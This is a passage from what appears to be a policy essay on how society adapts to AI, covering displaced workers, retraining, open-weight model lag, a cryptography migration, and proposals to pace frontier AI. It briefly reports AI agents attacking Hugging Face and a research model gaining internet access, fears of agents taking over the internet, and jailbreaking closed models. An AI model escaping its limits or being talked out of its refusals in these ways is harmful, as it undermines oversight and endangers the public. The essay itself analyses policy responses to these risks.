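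| | Cyberattacks | Chemical and biological attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Reliance on digital services | Population density and general health |
| Coping capacity | Security professionals, how widely people install patches | Emergency plans, medical stockpiles |
| Adaptive capacity | Training of future specialists, security standards | Screening of DNA orders, long-term planning |

An assessor could fill in the table from public statistics or by asking officials and outside experts. Gandhi and colleagues used public data for Australia, but did not give the country an overall score. They could identify gaps but not say whether Australia was well prepared, because they had no agreed standard of adequate resilience and no comparable results from other countries. For biological risks they could use the Global Health Security Index, which publishes useful detail behind its scores, but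 they found no cybersecurity index that did the same.

That index also illustrates a limit of the method. Its 2019 edition ranked the United States as the best-prepared country, shortly before COVID-19 killed more than a million Americans. The country did have excellent laboratories and a great deal of money, but an index of resources could not show how well its leaders would use them.

Some of the cyber indicators have similar problems. Gandhi and colleagues suggest estimating a country's supply of security professionals from how many people there use GitHub, a website for sharing code, but most programmers are not security specialists. How quickly organisations install patches is a better indicator, but a bank that installed every patch within hours would score very well even if one of those patches took its services offline.

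The scores can also go out of date. For example, EconoTimes reports that the proposed US budget for 2027 would cut $707 million from the federal cybersecurity agency's programmes, though Congress would have to approve it. Gandhi and colleagues accept that their method captures only one moment, and they want assessors to treat the result as a preliminary guide.

Drills could supply some of the missing evidence. A hospital can switch to its backup systems and time how long staff take to recover patient records, and a government can pay researchers to keep sending disguised orders to DNA suppliers. Both tests would measure what people do under pressure, and repeating them each year would show whether their performance was improving.

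## Helping workers adjust to lost jobs

Patches and stockpiles don't help people who lose their jobs to AI. These workers are usually promised that new work will appear and that they can move to it. Economists have followed enough displaced workers for long enough to check how often this happens.

### What happened to people who lost their jobs

In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1992) used quarterly earnings records for employees in Pennsylvania from 1974 to 1986 to study people who had spent at least six years with one firm and left it between 1980 and 1986. The records did not show who had quit, so they concentrated on firms that had shrunk by more than 30%, where most people who left had probably lost their jobs. They used the pay of long-serving workers who stayed employed to estimate what those who left would otherwise have earned.

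Six years later, the displaced workers were still earning 25% less than expected, which is at the top of the range that Acemoglu and colleagues cite. Their pay had begun to slip about three years before they left, and it showed little sign of recovering after the third year. The size of the long-term loss depended on where people found work next:

| Old job | New job in the same industry | New industry, same sector | New sector |
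|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 20% | 18% | 38% |
| Outside manufacturing | 18% | 22% | 34% |

Workers who changed sector lost the most, which is discouraging for plans to retrain factory workers for other sectors, though these workers may also have had the fewest options. Even those who found a job in the same narrow industry lost about a fifth of their earnings. Something that had raised their pay in the old job did not carry over to the new one, and Jacobson and colleagues could not identify it.

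Pennsylvania had a severe recession in those years, but that explains only part of the result. By the study's estimate, the losses would have been about 30% smaller in a labour market as strong as Philadelphia's. The figures also leave out anyone who went a whole calendar year without wages in the state, so they don't cover people who never worked again.

A local economy can recover even when its displaced workers do not. In *Places versus People*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025) studied parts of the United States that faced growing competition from Chinese imports in the 2000s. After 2010, employment in these places more than recovered, but almost all of the recovery came from young adults and immigrants taking their first American jobs there. Few former factory workers moved into the growing industries. Most stayed in the area and kept working, but their earnings never fully recovered.

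The share of the population in work also stayed low. Suppose a town of 10,000 adults has 6,000 jobs, loses 600 of them and later gains 900. It now has 300 more jobs than it started with, but if the adult population has grown to 11,500, the share in work has fallen from 60% to about 55%.

The closest historical parallel to an AI system taking over an occupation may be the automation of the telephone exchange. In 1920, telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for American women. Over the next twenty years AT&T, the country's main telephone company, replaced operators with mechanical switches across more than half its network. It converted most places in a single step, and the timing was partly a matter of chance. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got dial telephones in 1924, but Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, didn't get them until 1939.

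In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) used these differences to measure what happened to two groups of women. The first group were too young to have been operators when their city switched. They were as likely to have a job as they would have been without the switch, even though the number of young operators had fallen by 50–80%. More of them became typists and secretaries, or served food, and there is no clear evidence that wages fell. Most of the extra secretaries worked in industries that had not employed secretaries before, which suggests that businesses found new uses for the available workers.

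The second group were already operators. Feigenbaum and Gross traced them from one census to the next, using family trees to follow women who changed their names when they married. Ten years later, those who had been over 25 were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working at all than similar operators in cities that had not switched. This difference accounts for more than half of the older women whom the machines displaced. Operators of all ages who still worked were in occupations that paid about 5% less.

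So the promised new work did appear in these cases, but it went largely to other people. As in the Industrial Revolution, the next generation did much better than the workers who had lost their trade.

### Retraining

One remedy is to teach displaced workers new skills. The strongest American test is a randomised trial of job centres funded under the Workforce Investment Act. Between November 2011 and April 2013, the research firm Mathematica and its partners randomly assigned more than 34,000 job seekers to one of three levels of help. The first group could use only the basic services open to everyone, the second also got individual help from staff, and the third could get funded training as well.

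The U.S. Department of Labor's *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (2018) found that help from staff raised earnings, but training did not appear to, at least within 30 months. The evidence on training is inconclusive because the groups being compared enrolled in courses at similar rates. For example, if 50% of one group trained and 40% of the other did, and training raised a person's earnings by $2,000 a year, the groups' average earnings would differ by only $200, which is easy to miss. The programmes also spend little on each person, roughly $260, because about $1.8 billion is spread over about 7 million people.

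Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), a federal programme for people who lost their jobs to foreign competition, offered much more help to far fewer people. It typically paid $10,000 a year for two years of training, plus $15,000 a year in unemployment benefits during the training. A government investigator first had to decide whether imports had caused the layoff, and some investigators approved many more cases than others.

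Whether laid-off workers got help with retraining could depend on who handled their case. In *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, Hyman (2018) treated this as a kind of lottery and compared similar groups among about 300,000 workers. Those who got help gave up about $10,000 in earnings while they trained, but ten years later they had earned about $50,000 more in total than those who didn't. A third of the gain came from higher wages and the rest from working more.

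Their advantage had disappeared by the tenth year. The gains faded only in states where courses were short, so Hyman suspects that the new skills went out of date. He estimates that the programme returned between 0% and 9.1% a year on its costs, and thinks the true figure is probably higher because some people who won approval never enrolled.

An earlier evaluation, by Mathematica in 2012, was much less favourable. It put the net cost to society at $53,802 per participant (Leibenluft, 2026, *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers*). But it followed people for only four years, during a deep recession, and compared them with unemployed workers who may have differed in other ways. Hyman's estimate deserves more weight because workers had no influence over which investigator handled their case.

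TAA's bigger failure was that it did not reach most of the people it was meant to help. Chinese imports may have eliminated as many as 2 million American jobs in the early to mid-2000s, but fewer than 50,000 people a year entered TAA training between 2004 and 2006. Congress let the programme lapse in 2022.

### Wage insurance

Some displaced workers need an incentive to accept a lower-paid job more than they need new skills. Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) offered wage insurance to people aged 50 or over who took such jobs. It paid up to half of the difference in wages for up to two years, with a total limit of $10,000. Someone who moved from a $40,000 job to a $32,000 one could receive $4,000 a year.

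The age limit made the scheme easy to evaluate, because workers aged 49 and 51 are much alike. According to Liberty Street Economics' *Wage Insurance* (2024), which draws on a study of 76,500 displaced workers, eligibility raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points in the first two years. Eligible workers earned about $18,000 more over four years, not counting the subsidy, mostly because they went back to work sooner. The government recovered the cost through higher tax revenue and lower spending on unemployment benefits.

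Few policies for displaced workers do as well, but the result applies to people near 50 who had lost their jobs to trade. The economists warn that if many more workers could claim wage insurance, employers might offer lower wages, knowing the government would make up part of the difference. The insurance also pays nothing to someone who cannot find a job.

### Income support and a share of the profits

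Income support can reach people who find no new job, but replacing all their lost earnings would be expensive. The typical displaced worker in Pennsylvania was 37 and lost about $6,000 a year in 1987 dollars. If that loss lasted until age 65, replacing it would cost about $168,000. American unemployment benefits normally stop after about six months.

A government also has to decide who qualifies. Leibenluft thinks most support should be open to everyone who loses a job, whatever the reason, and TAA's record helps explain why. Officials approved 81% of applications in 1980 but fewer than 15% in each of the next two years, after the Reagan administration took a harder line. Proving that AI caused a layoff would be even harder than proving that imports did, since a company can adopt AI, lose customers and move work abroad in the same year. A scheme just for AI might also give a lawyer replaced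 by AI more help than a cleaner whose employer had gone bankrupt.

Paying everyone avoids these decisions but costs far more. Giving $1,000 a month to each of about 260 million American adults would cost $3.1 trillion a year, before any savings on other benefits. Most of the money would go to people who had not lost a job.

The public could also own part of the AI industry and share its profits. Alaska does something similar with oil, paying its residents a yearly dividend from a state fund. Suppose a national fund owned a tenth of AI companies worth a combined $5 trillion and paid out 4% of its value each year. It would have $20 billion to distribute, or about $59 for each of 340 million Americans. The same money would give 2 million displaced workers $10,000 each, but then officials would again have to choose who got it.

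The dividend would be much larger if AI companies took over a large share of the economy, so the fund would pay most when people most needed it. That makes it a reasonable form of insurance, though it wouldn't much help someone who loses her job next year. The government would have to buy the shares or take them through taxes, and it would then profit from companies it is supposed to regulate.

### Jobs and AI in 2026

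It is still unclear how many jobs AI will displace. In March 2026 Leibenluft described the research as inconclusive and sometimes contradictory. He added that it was very uncertain whether the losses would be concentrated in particular occupations, industries or regions, and whether they would fall mainly on well-paid or low-paid workers.

Counting the layoffs that companies blame on AI would not settle the question. A company might blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, because AI sounds better to investors than falling sales. It might also use AI to avoid hiring, which produces no layoffs.

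Researchers can estimate AI's effect on jobs more accurately by comparing occupations. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes a 2025 analysis of payroll records by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, who found that employment of young workers fell in the occupations most exposed to AI but not in less exposed ones. Something other than AI may have caused the decline. The analysis also doesn't show whether these young people found other work, as young women did when the telephone exchanges stopped hiring.

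*How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) estimates which workers would cope best with losing a job. It rates 356 occupations on workers' savings and age, how easily their skills transfer, and how many jobs there are nearby. Of the 37.1 million workers most exposed to AI, 26.5 million are in occupations with an above-average ability to cope. Another 6.1 million have high exposure and a low ability to cope, and 86% of them are women, according to Brookings' *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*. Many do clerical work, which provided jobs for young women when AT&T stopped needing operators.

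The first figure is somewhat reassuring, because a software developer with savings can afford to search for longer than a receptionist can. But these are averages for whole occupations, and many people in well-paid occupations have no savings. The ratings are also predictions, since Manning and Aguirre did not observe what happened to people after they lost their jobs to AI. Transferable skills are worth much less if AI is also taking over the other jobs that use them.

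### Whether the new jobs will last

A mechanical telephone switch could connect calls but not type letters, so a woman who might have become an operator could become a typist instead. An AI system that answers calls can already type letters too, and a later version may be able to do whatever job a call handler retrains for.

Suppose that each year AI takes over 10% of the remaining jobs that people retrain for. After a two-year course, 81% of those jobs would still exist, and five years later only 48% would. Hyman's trainees needed several years in work to recoup what they and the government had spent, so retraining would then often be a bad investment.

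Wage insurance and help from job-centre staff get people into vacancies sooner, which is little use if there are too few vacancies. Even telephone automation seems to have done lasting damage where demand was weak. Feigenbaum and Gross find that the lost jobs appear to have outweighed the new ones in cities that depended heavily on manufacturing or that the Depression had hit hard.

Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, expects slower change than this. He argues that no laboratory advance will suddenly put everyone out of work, because a capability affects the economy only as people find ways to use it. When adoption is slow, a firm can shrink by not replacing people who leave, which spares its current staff but makes it harder for young people to start their careers. Narayanan still thinks that jobs will become radically different. He makes an exception to his expectation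 of slow change for a sudden break, such as AI systems that rapidly improve themselves.

People may also want a person to do some work even when a machine could do it better. Computers have beaten the best human chess players since the 1990s, but audiences still follow human tournaments. Parents may likewise prefer human nursery teachers, and patients may prefer human nurses. But people may not act on this preference when a human costs much more. If a human tutor costs $50 an hour and an AI tutor costs almost nothing, many parents who would rather have the human will choose the AI. Parents also need an income to pay a tutor, and they may not have one if AI has taken their work too.

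These are good reasons to expect that some work will remain, but weaker reasons to expect enough of it, or to expect that a 55-year-old bookkeeper will be able to get it.

### Who pays for adapting

Even if there is enough new work, the people who have to adapt rarely chose the change. Leibenluft objects to corporate leaders who treat job losses as inevitable and then leave it mainly to workers to "retool". Most of the 386 experts surveyed for the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the Age of AI* (2026) likewise said that individual "grit" and adapting after the fact would not be enough.

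The economic case for accepting a disruptive change is usually that the winners gain more than the losers lose. In 1939 the economist Nicholas Kaldor pointed out, in an argument about tariffs, that a government could then tax the winners to compensate the losers and leave nobody worse off. Suppose an AI system saves a million customers $100 each and costs 1,000 workers $30,000 each. The customers gain $100 million and the workers lose $30 million, so full compensation would still leave the customers $70 million better off. But the net gain is also $70 million if the workers get nothing. In that case, telling them to adapt amounts to asking each of them to give up $30,000 so that other people can save $100 each.

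One reply is that nobody has a right to keep a job forever, and that poor customers, who benefit from lower prices, didn't choose the technology either. This is a good argument against making employers save every job, but a weak one against compensating workers, because the gains are large enough to pay for it.

Workers who have lost their jobs are in a weak position to make that demand. They have lost the workplace where they might have organised, and they can no longer threaten to strike. Unions mostly represent people who still have jobs, so they concentrate on preventing layoffs. By the 1970s American unions were calling TAA "burial insurance". Leibenluft adds that the programme became an excuse to avoid trade policies that might have saved some of the jobs.

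People who want AI to spread also have a selfish reason to compensate workers who lose their jobs. In the 2004 US election, voters punished the governing party more for jobs lost to foreign competition than for other job losses, according to research by Yotam Margalit that Leibenluft cites. The effect was larger where officials had rejected more of the workers who applied for Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA).

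When President Kennedy proposed that programme, he said that people hurt by foreign competition "should not be required to bear the full brunt of the impact". In the programme's first six years, the government received 26 applications for help and approved none.

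## How much time society has to adapt, and proposals to gain more

A good response to a new AI capability can come too late because it takes time to carry out. A retraining course can take two years, and most of the flaws that Anthropic reported to open-source maintainers were still unpatched seven months into Project Glasswing. How often responses come too late depends on how much warning people get and whether anyone can give them more.

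### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the warning time between a capability's first demonstration and its wide availability.

Toner shares the fear behind most proposals to restrict AI: advanced models may make it much easier to attack a power grid or build a biological weapon, some people will try, and a single success could be catastrophic. Many who accept this conclude that governments must keep such models scarce indefinitely by tracking chips, guarding the models' weights and building in safeguards. She thinks this would not work for long and would damage people's freedom.

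Like Bernardi and colleagues, Toner expects any fixed level of ability to become cheap to match. She says a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip in a laptop a couple of years later, so a government that wanted to keep that ability scarce would have to watch more people each year. She imagines a world where a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium, until anyone with enough land is a suspect because soil contains traces of it.

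She would instead treat the buffer as a deadline for preparing, and much of that work doesn't involve AI. While a capability is still rare, governments could train the operators of power and water systems, pay for defensive software that uses the best models, and stockpile protective equipment for a pandemic.

Toner sees two ways to get a longer buffer. Developers can delay the spread of a capability by keeping their newest models on their own servers, which she supports as long as nobody expects the delay to last. People can also forecast a capability and start preparing before anyone has demonstrated it. AI companies already run trials of how much their models help novices with dangerous biology, and by 2025 she thought the results were clear enough to start preparing.

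### How long the buffer is

The lag between closed models and open-weight ones roughly indicates how long the buffer is. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days since the best closed models first reached the score of today's best open ones. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares how long a task each kind of model can complete, and also gives an average from the research group Epoch AI. The best figure for hacking ability comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Mantell and Stewart (2026) list among Epoch's October findings in *The Epoch Brief*.

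| What is compared | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|
| General score, best open-weight model, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| General score, best American open-weight model, same date | 177 days |
| Epoch's general index, average | About 4 months |
| Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| Hacking ability | 6–7 months |

These figures could be too short or too long. Developers test models before releasing them, so a capability is first demonstrated before it appears publicly, though outsiders may not hear about it. Running a large open-weight model also takes expensive hardware. But a criminal who can talk a closed model out of its refusals doesn't need to wait for an open one. Toner also worries that someone might find a technique that suddenly makes already downloaded models much better at hacking, which would leave almost no warning.

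Suppose officials take one month to notice a new hacking capability, companies take two months to write a defence, and their customers take six months to install it, for a total of nine months. If attackers get the capability six and a half months after it first appears, they have it for two and a half months before the defence is in place. A forecast that let everyone start three months earlier would close that gap with about two weeks to spare.

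Few defences other than software are that quick. Training a generation of security specialists, for instance, would take years.

### Replacing weak cryptography

An unusually favourable test of society's ability to adapt began on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. The companies found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses had always existed, but nobody had publicly reported them. The companies told the US government first, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the public was in no immediate danger.

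They did not name the affected algorithms. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had received a briefing, advised people to assume the worst about anything that used RSA or elliptic curves, two common kinds of cryptography. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) includes his advice and a call from eight large technology companies to switch "as soon as possible".

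Replacements were ready before anyone noticed this risk, because people had spent years preparing for another one. Cryptographers have known for decades that a large quantum computer could break common encryption methods, so the American standards agency NIST began looking for replacements in 2016 and published the first three in 2024. In October 2026 it added a roadmap for installing them (Dille, 2026, *NIST issues roadmap for transition to post-quantum encryption standards*). The companies say that the new weaknesses don't affect these standards, which rely on different mathematics.

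Only installation remained, and the official plans allowed a lot of time for it. The federal dates come from the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) and The Hacker News (2026), and Google's from Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026).

| Deadline | What should have switched by then |
|---|---|
| First half of 2027 | Anthropic's and OpenAI's own systems |
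| End of 2027 | A federal pilot project |
| 2029 | Google's own systems |
| End of 2030 | Important federal systems, for agreeing on secret keys |
| End of 2031 | Important federal systems, for digital signatures |
| 2035 | The federal government, under the target set in 2022 |

If other developers could find the same weaknesses 93 days after the announcement, they would do so by 8 March 2027. With a lag of six or seven months, they would find them in June or early July. In that case Anthropic and OpenAI, which plan to finish by the end of June and sooner for critical systems, would be roughly on time. A federal agency that took until its deadline would be more than three years late.

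This is a crude calculation. The models that found the weaknesses were more advanced than the public ones used to measure the lag, so rivals may need longer. But rivals can search with more confidence now that they know there are weaknesses to find, and the discoveries came some time before the announcement.

Part of the harm may be impossible to prevent. The National Security Agency (NSA) warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decode later. If a spy copies a hospital's records in 2026 and learns to decode them in 2029, the hospital's switch to new encryption in 2027 won't protect those records.

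Hurrying is also risky, as the outages of November 2026 suggested. Richard Horne, who heads Britain's cybersecurity agency, told Otto's readers that most organisations should still take "a measured approach". Some old equipment can't run the new methods. Chris Hickman of the security company Keyfactor expects the switch to be hardest for critical infrastructure operators that lack money and staff.

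The replacements may not last forever either. That same week Anthropic published separate research that weakens the mathematics behind two of the new standards. The company found no practical way to break them, but said it was "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run. Otto's early report connected the NSA's warning to this research, though Anthropic and OpenAI later said the weaknesses they had reported were unrelated. Either way, organisations have good reason to record where they use cryptography and make it easy to replace, since they may have to replace it again.

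### Whether change will be slow

A buffer of a few months would matter less if new capabilities took decades to affect the world. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect roughly that in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They separate the invention of a capability from its use, because somebody first has to turn it into a product, firms have to reorganise around the product, and regulators may have to approve it. Electric power did little to raise factory productivity for nearly forty years after the first central power station, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and the work inside them.

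In November 2026 they restated their view with a colleague in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and very capable models to remain widely available, but they still think human and organisational change will set the pace. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but a clinical trial still takes years. They also doubt that AI can yet do open-ended research, because in their tests expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote.

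Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, disagrees about the speed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because AI now helps to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. If this continues, each buffer might get shorter, and several dangerous capabilities might arrive before society has dealt with the first.

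The rejected papers are only limited evidence against this. Kapoor and colleagues themselves say that AI has improved rapidly at tasks where success is easy to check, and AI research contains many such tasks, such as making a program train a model faster. An AI system could therefore speed up research a lot without being able to choose a good question or write an acceptable paper. People would still have to do the rest, which would limit how much faster the research could go. Epoch AI's tests also point to a limit. Mantell and Stewart report that six models tested on 11 realistic tasks from Epoch's own work were not ready to take over the jobs.

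Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is more reassuring about jobs than about security. If a hospital needs two years to approve and install an AI system, its staff have two years to adjust. But the same committees, budgets and tests also delay the hospital's defences, and a criminal can use AI to attack it without a committee's approval. Attackers who need materials or a laboratory do face practical obstacles, so slow change is a better reason for optimism about biological weapons than about hacking.

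### Amodei's pacing plan

Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that developers keep training models but take long enough over each one to make it safe, and that outsiders confirm they have done so. He was worried by faster progress and by the incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

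His September essay has three steps:

1. Each leading company lets outside evaluators work inside it, with roughly the access of an employee.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

The embedded evaluators would check whether a company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both how it trains models and the finished products. Bank supervisors sometimes work similarly. The evaluators matter to the later steps because a company is unlikely to slow down for long if it can't tell whether its rivals have. Anthropic committed to this step alone, and had begun working with evaluators by the time of the second essay.

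In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) turns the plan into five principles for a law. Companies would have to assess the risks of new models, submit to outside testing and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set a speed limit on using AI to improve AI and let the government control the pace of frontier AI development more generally. Amodei still opposes a pause, which he calls infeasible and undesirable.

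Under the speed limit, a company that trained a model significantly more capable than earlier ones would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a regulator could lengthen the wait. Researchers would have to keep using the old model to build the next one, but the new model could do other work in the meantime, including safety research.

Anthropic is trying a shorter version on itself. It will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company also postponed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, so investors apparently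 didn't expect these steps to cost it much.

They may be right. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated the effects with a model that his group, the AI Futures Project, uses to forecast AI progress:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
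| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are median estimates with wide uncertainty, and they rest on the generous assumption that companies apply the wait to every small improvement. Postponing one training run by six weeks gains even less, two or three days in the same model, because research continues during the delay and the run can use better methods when it starts. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

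The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks 14 days is far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he assumes for the sake of argument that rapid self-improvement would run through six more generations of Anthropic's models, so the 14-day waits would total 84 days. Lifland views the experiment more favorably, partly because it gives a company practice at slowing down.

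### Promises, proposals and laws

OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI writes that its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

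On 29 September, during that pause, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), so the title of webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) makes it sound stronger than it is. The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

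Audits and board meetings could lead a company to hold back a dangerous model, but they don't set the speed of AI development. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves".

The SAFE AI Act would go further. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes it as a discussion draft with one Republican backer. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for some of the harm their models do to third parties, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. But most of its measures would not take effect until 18 months after passage. If Congress passed the draft in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028, well after the end of the 6 to 12 months that Amodei worried about in September 2026.

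| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Deadlines for federal agencies to replace cryptography | Binding, by executive order |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Voluntary, under way |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Voluntary, an experiment |
| Anthropic's delayed training run | Voluntary, under way |
| OpenAI's pause | Voluntary, over |
| White House accord | Voluntary |
| 60–90-day wait | Proposed |
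| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft |

Nothing in the table that would slow an AI developer is binding. A company can abandon a voluntary wait at any time, and will be most tempted to when a rival is catching up. This is a good argument for a law, and Amodei accepts it. He would also let states pass stricter rules in most areas and keep companies liable for harm they carelessly cause, according to passages quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

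### When only the leader slows down

Supporters of pacing usually describe it as a way to give society more time. For misuse, whether it does depends on what the other developers do. Suppose the leading developer would reach a dangerous hacking capability in January 2028, and developers of open-weight models would match it in July. Now suppose the leader slows down and gets there six months later.

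| | Leader | Open-weight models | Buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody slows down | January 2028 | July 2028 | 6 months |
| Only the leader is delayed | July 2028 | July 2028 | None |
| Followers lose 3 months | July 2028 | October 2028 | 3 months |
| Followers lose 6 months too | July 2028 | January 2029 | 6 months |

The new buffer equals the old one plus the followers' delay, minus the leader's delay. If only the leader slows down, the capability becomes widely available on the same day as before, but defenders lose the six months they could have spent studying it and using it to find flaws first. If the leader slowed by more than six months, an open-weight developer would overtake it, and anyone could download the capability as soon as it existed.

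In practice the followers would probably lose some time too, because they learn from the leaders' published methods and can train their own models on leading models' answers. Nobody knows how much time they would lose.

Even when everyone slows down equally, the buffer starts later but doesn't get longer. The extra months are still useful for work that doesn't need the new model, such as replacing cryptography or filling a stockpile, if someone has foreseen the danger.

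American law can slow only some of the followers. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and by Raschka's figures the best American one was nearly three months further behind. Chinese developers now lag the leader by 93 days. If that lag would otherwise hold and nothing slowed them too, a rule that slowed every American developer by two months would cut it to about a month. Amodei wants to combine pacing with strict export controls on advanced chips. These figures support that combination, because the controls delay the followers.

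Anthropic and OpenAI make a related point about their own research, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who wrote that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The companies have a stake in this argument, but their case is a good example of it, because if neither had looked for the weaknesses, the first person to find them might have kept them secret.

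A developer worried only about misuse should therefore build a model on schedule, give it to defenders, and delay its release to everyone else, much as Anthropic did with Mythos. Slowing development makes more sense when the danger comes from the model rather than its users, since a model its developer can't control is dangerous even before anyone else has it. Toner limits her argument to misuse for much the same reason. She is far less confident that society could adapt to losing control of AI, and is open to restrictions on the most advanced computing clusters.

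### Whether a national slowdown is long enough

The AI Futures Project supports several parts of Amodei's plan but thinks it relies too much on slowing down within the United States. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and that the American lead over China is much shorter than that. He therefore wants to pause AI research soon and seek an agreement with China during the pause. If the talks failed, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing its lead.

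Scher and colleagues estimate that the United States leads the nearest Chinese company by about six months. If researchers needed five extra years to make superintelligence safe, using up that whole lead would give them only a tenth of the time. The United States would then have to choose between racing and falling behind.

Amodei is more optimistic about the science and thinks that even an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. But a year is twice as long as the estimated lead, and the proposed 60–90-day wait would gain only about two months before AI research was fully automated. By his own figures, then, he needs either a much longer wait or some way to slow China. His plan includes talks with China as well as the chip controls, and he welcomed a hotline that the two governments have set up to report AI incidents. Lifland complains that the second essay says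 little about such cooperation.

They also disagree about what to limit. Amodei would let the government block models that reach certain levels of capability before their safety has caught up. Lifland would prefer to cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research, because he thinks methods for measuring risk are too immature to prevent bitter disputes over each model. Computing power is easier to measure than risk, but a cap would restrict safe and dangerous research alike and would have to tighten over time.

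### What to do with the extra time

Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because nobody had a good answer for how to use the time. Models then were not good enough at deceiving people or acting autonomously to be worth studying for those dangers. He compares studying them to researching human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can do both, so researchers can use them to test methods of detecting and preventing bad behaviour.

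This is a convincing use of the time, but it is mostly work for AI companies and a fairly small number of researchers. Adaptation requires millions of other people to act, and few of them will notice that a laboratory has postponed a training run. The waiting period also would not keep a new model from the public, since it restricts only the model's use in AI research.

Kapoor and colleagues agree that slowing down can provide valuable time, but they want resilience, rather than slower progress, to be the main way to keep society safe. The two approaches could work together. For example, a government could use a 90-day delay before a new model's release to tell software companies which attacks the model makes easier, and to pay for small organisations to install the fixes. The AI company would have to share what it had learned, and funding would have to be ready before the 90 days began.

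Time alone doesn't seem to be enough for society to adapt. In 2022 the US government gave itself 13 years to replace its cryptography. NIST published the replacements two years later, but in December 2026 the NSA still had to urge the operators of the country's most sensitive systems to hurry.

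## Where adaptation fails

The switch to new cryptography is about as easy a test of adaptation as a society can expect. Defenders got a warning, a replacement already existed, and the organisations that must install it are still in charge of their own computers. Other dangers may lack these advantages. Adaptation generally needs four things:

1. Somebody notices the harm or sees it coming.
2. Society survives the first instance and can learn from it.
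3. The response spreads faster than the harm.
4. The people who have to respond still have the means and the authority to do so.

Cars met all four conditions, so the United States could take most of a century to make them safer. Foresight can sometimes make up for not meeting the second condition, as it did when NIST began looking for new encryption before quantum computers could break the old kind. But this works only if people correctly foresee the kind of harm.

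Climate policy has a useful distinction between soft and hard limits to adaptation. At a soft limit, a response exists, but the people who need it can't get it or can't get it in time. For example, irrigation might save a farmer's crops from drought, but she can't afford it. At a hard limit, no response would be enough. Once the sea is too warm for a coral reef, no amount of money will keep the reef alive where it is.

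Soft and hard limits need different remedies. More money, staff or time can overcome a soft limit, and slowing the technology down may provide the time. At a hard limit, the only protection is to prevent the danger. Limits can also change, since a disease that no hospital can treat today may be treatable after someone invents a drug.

### Routine cyber misuse

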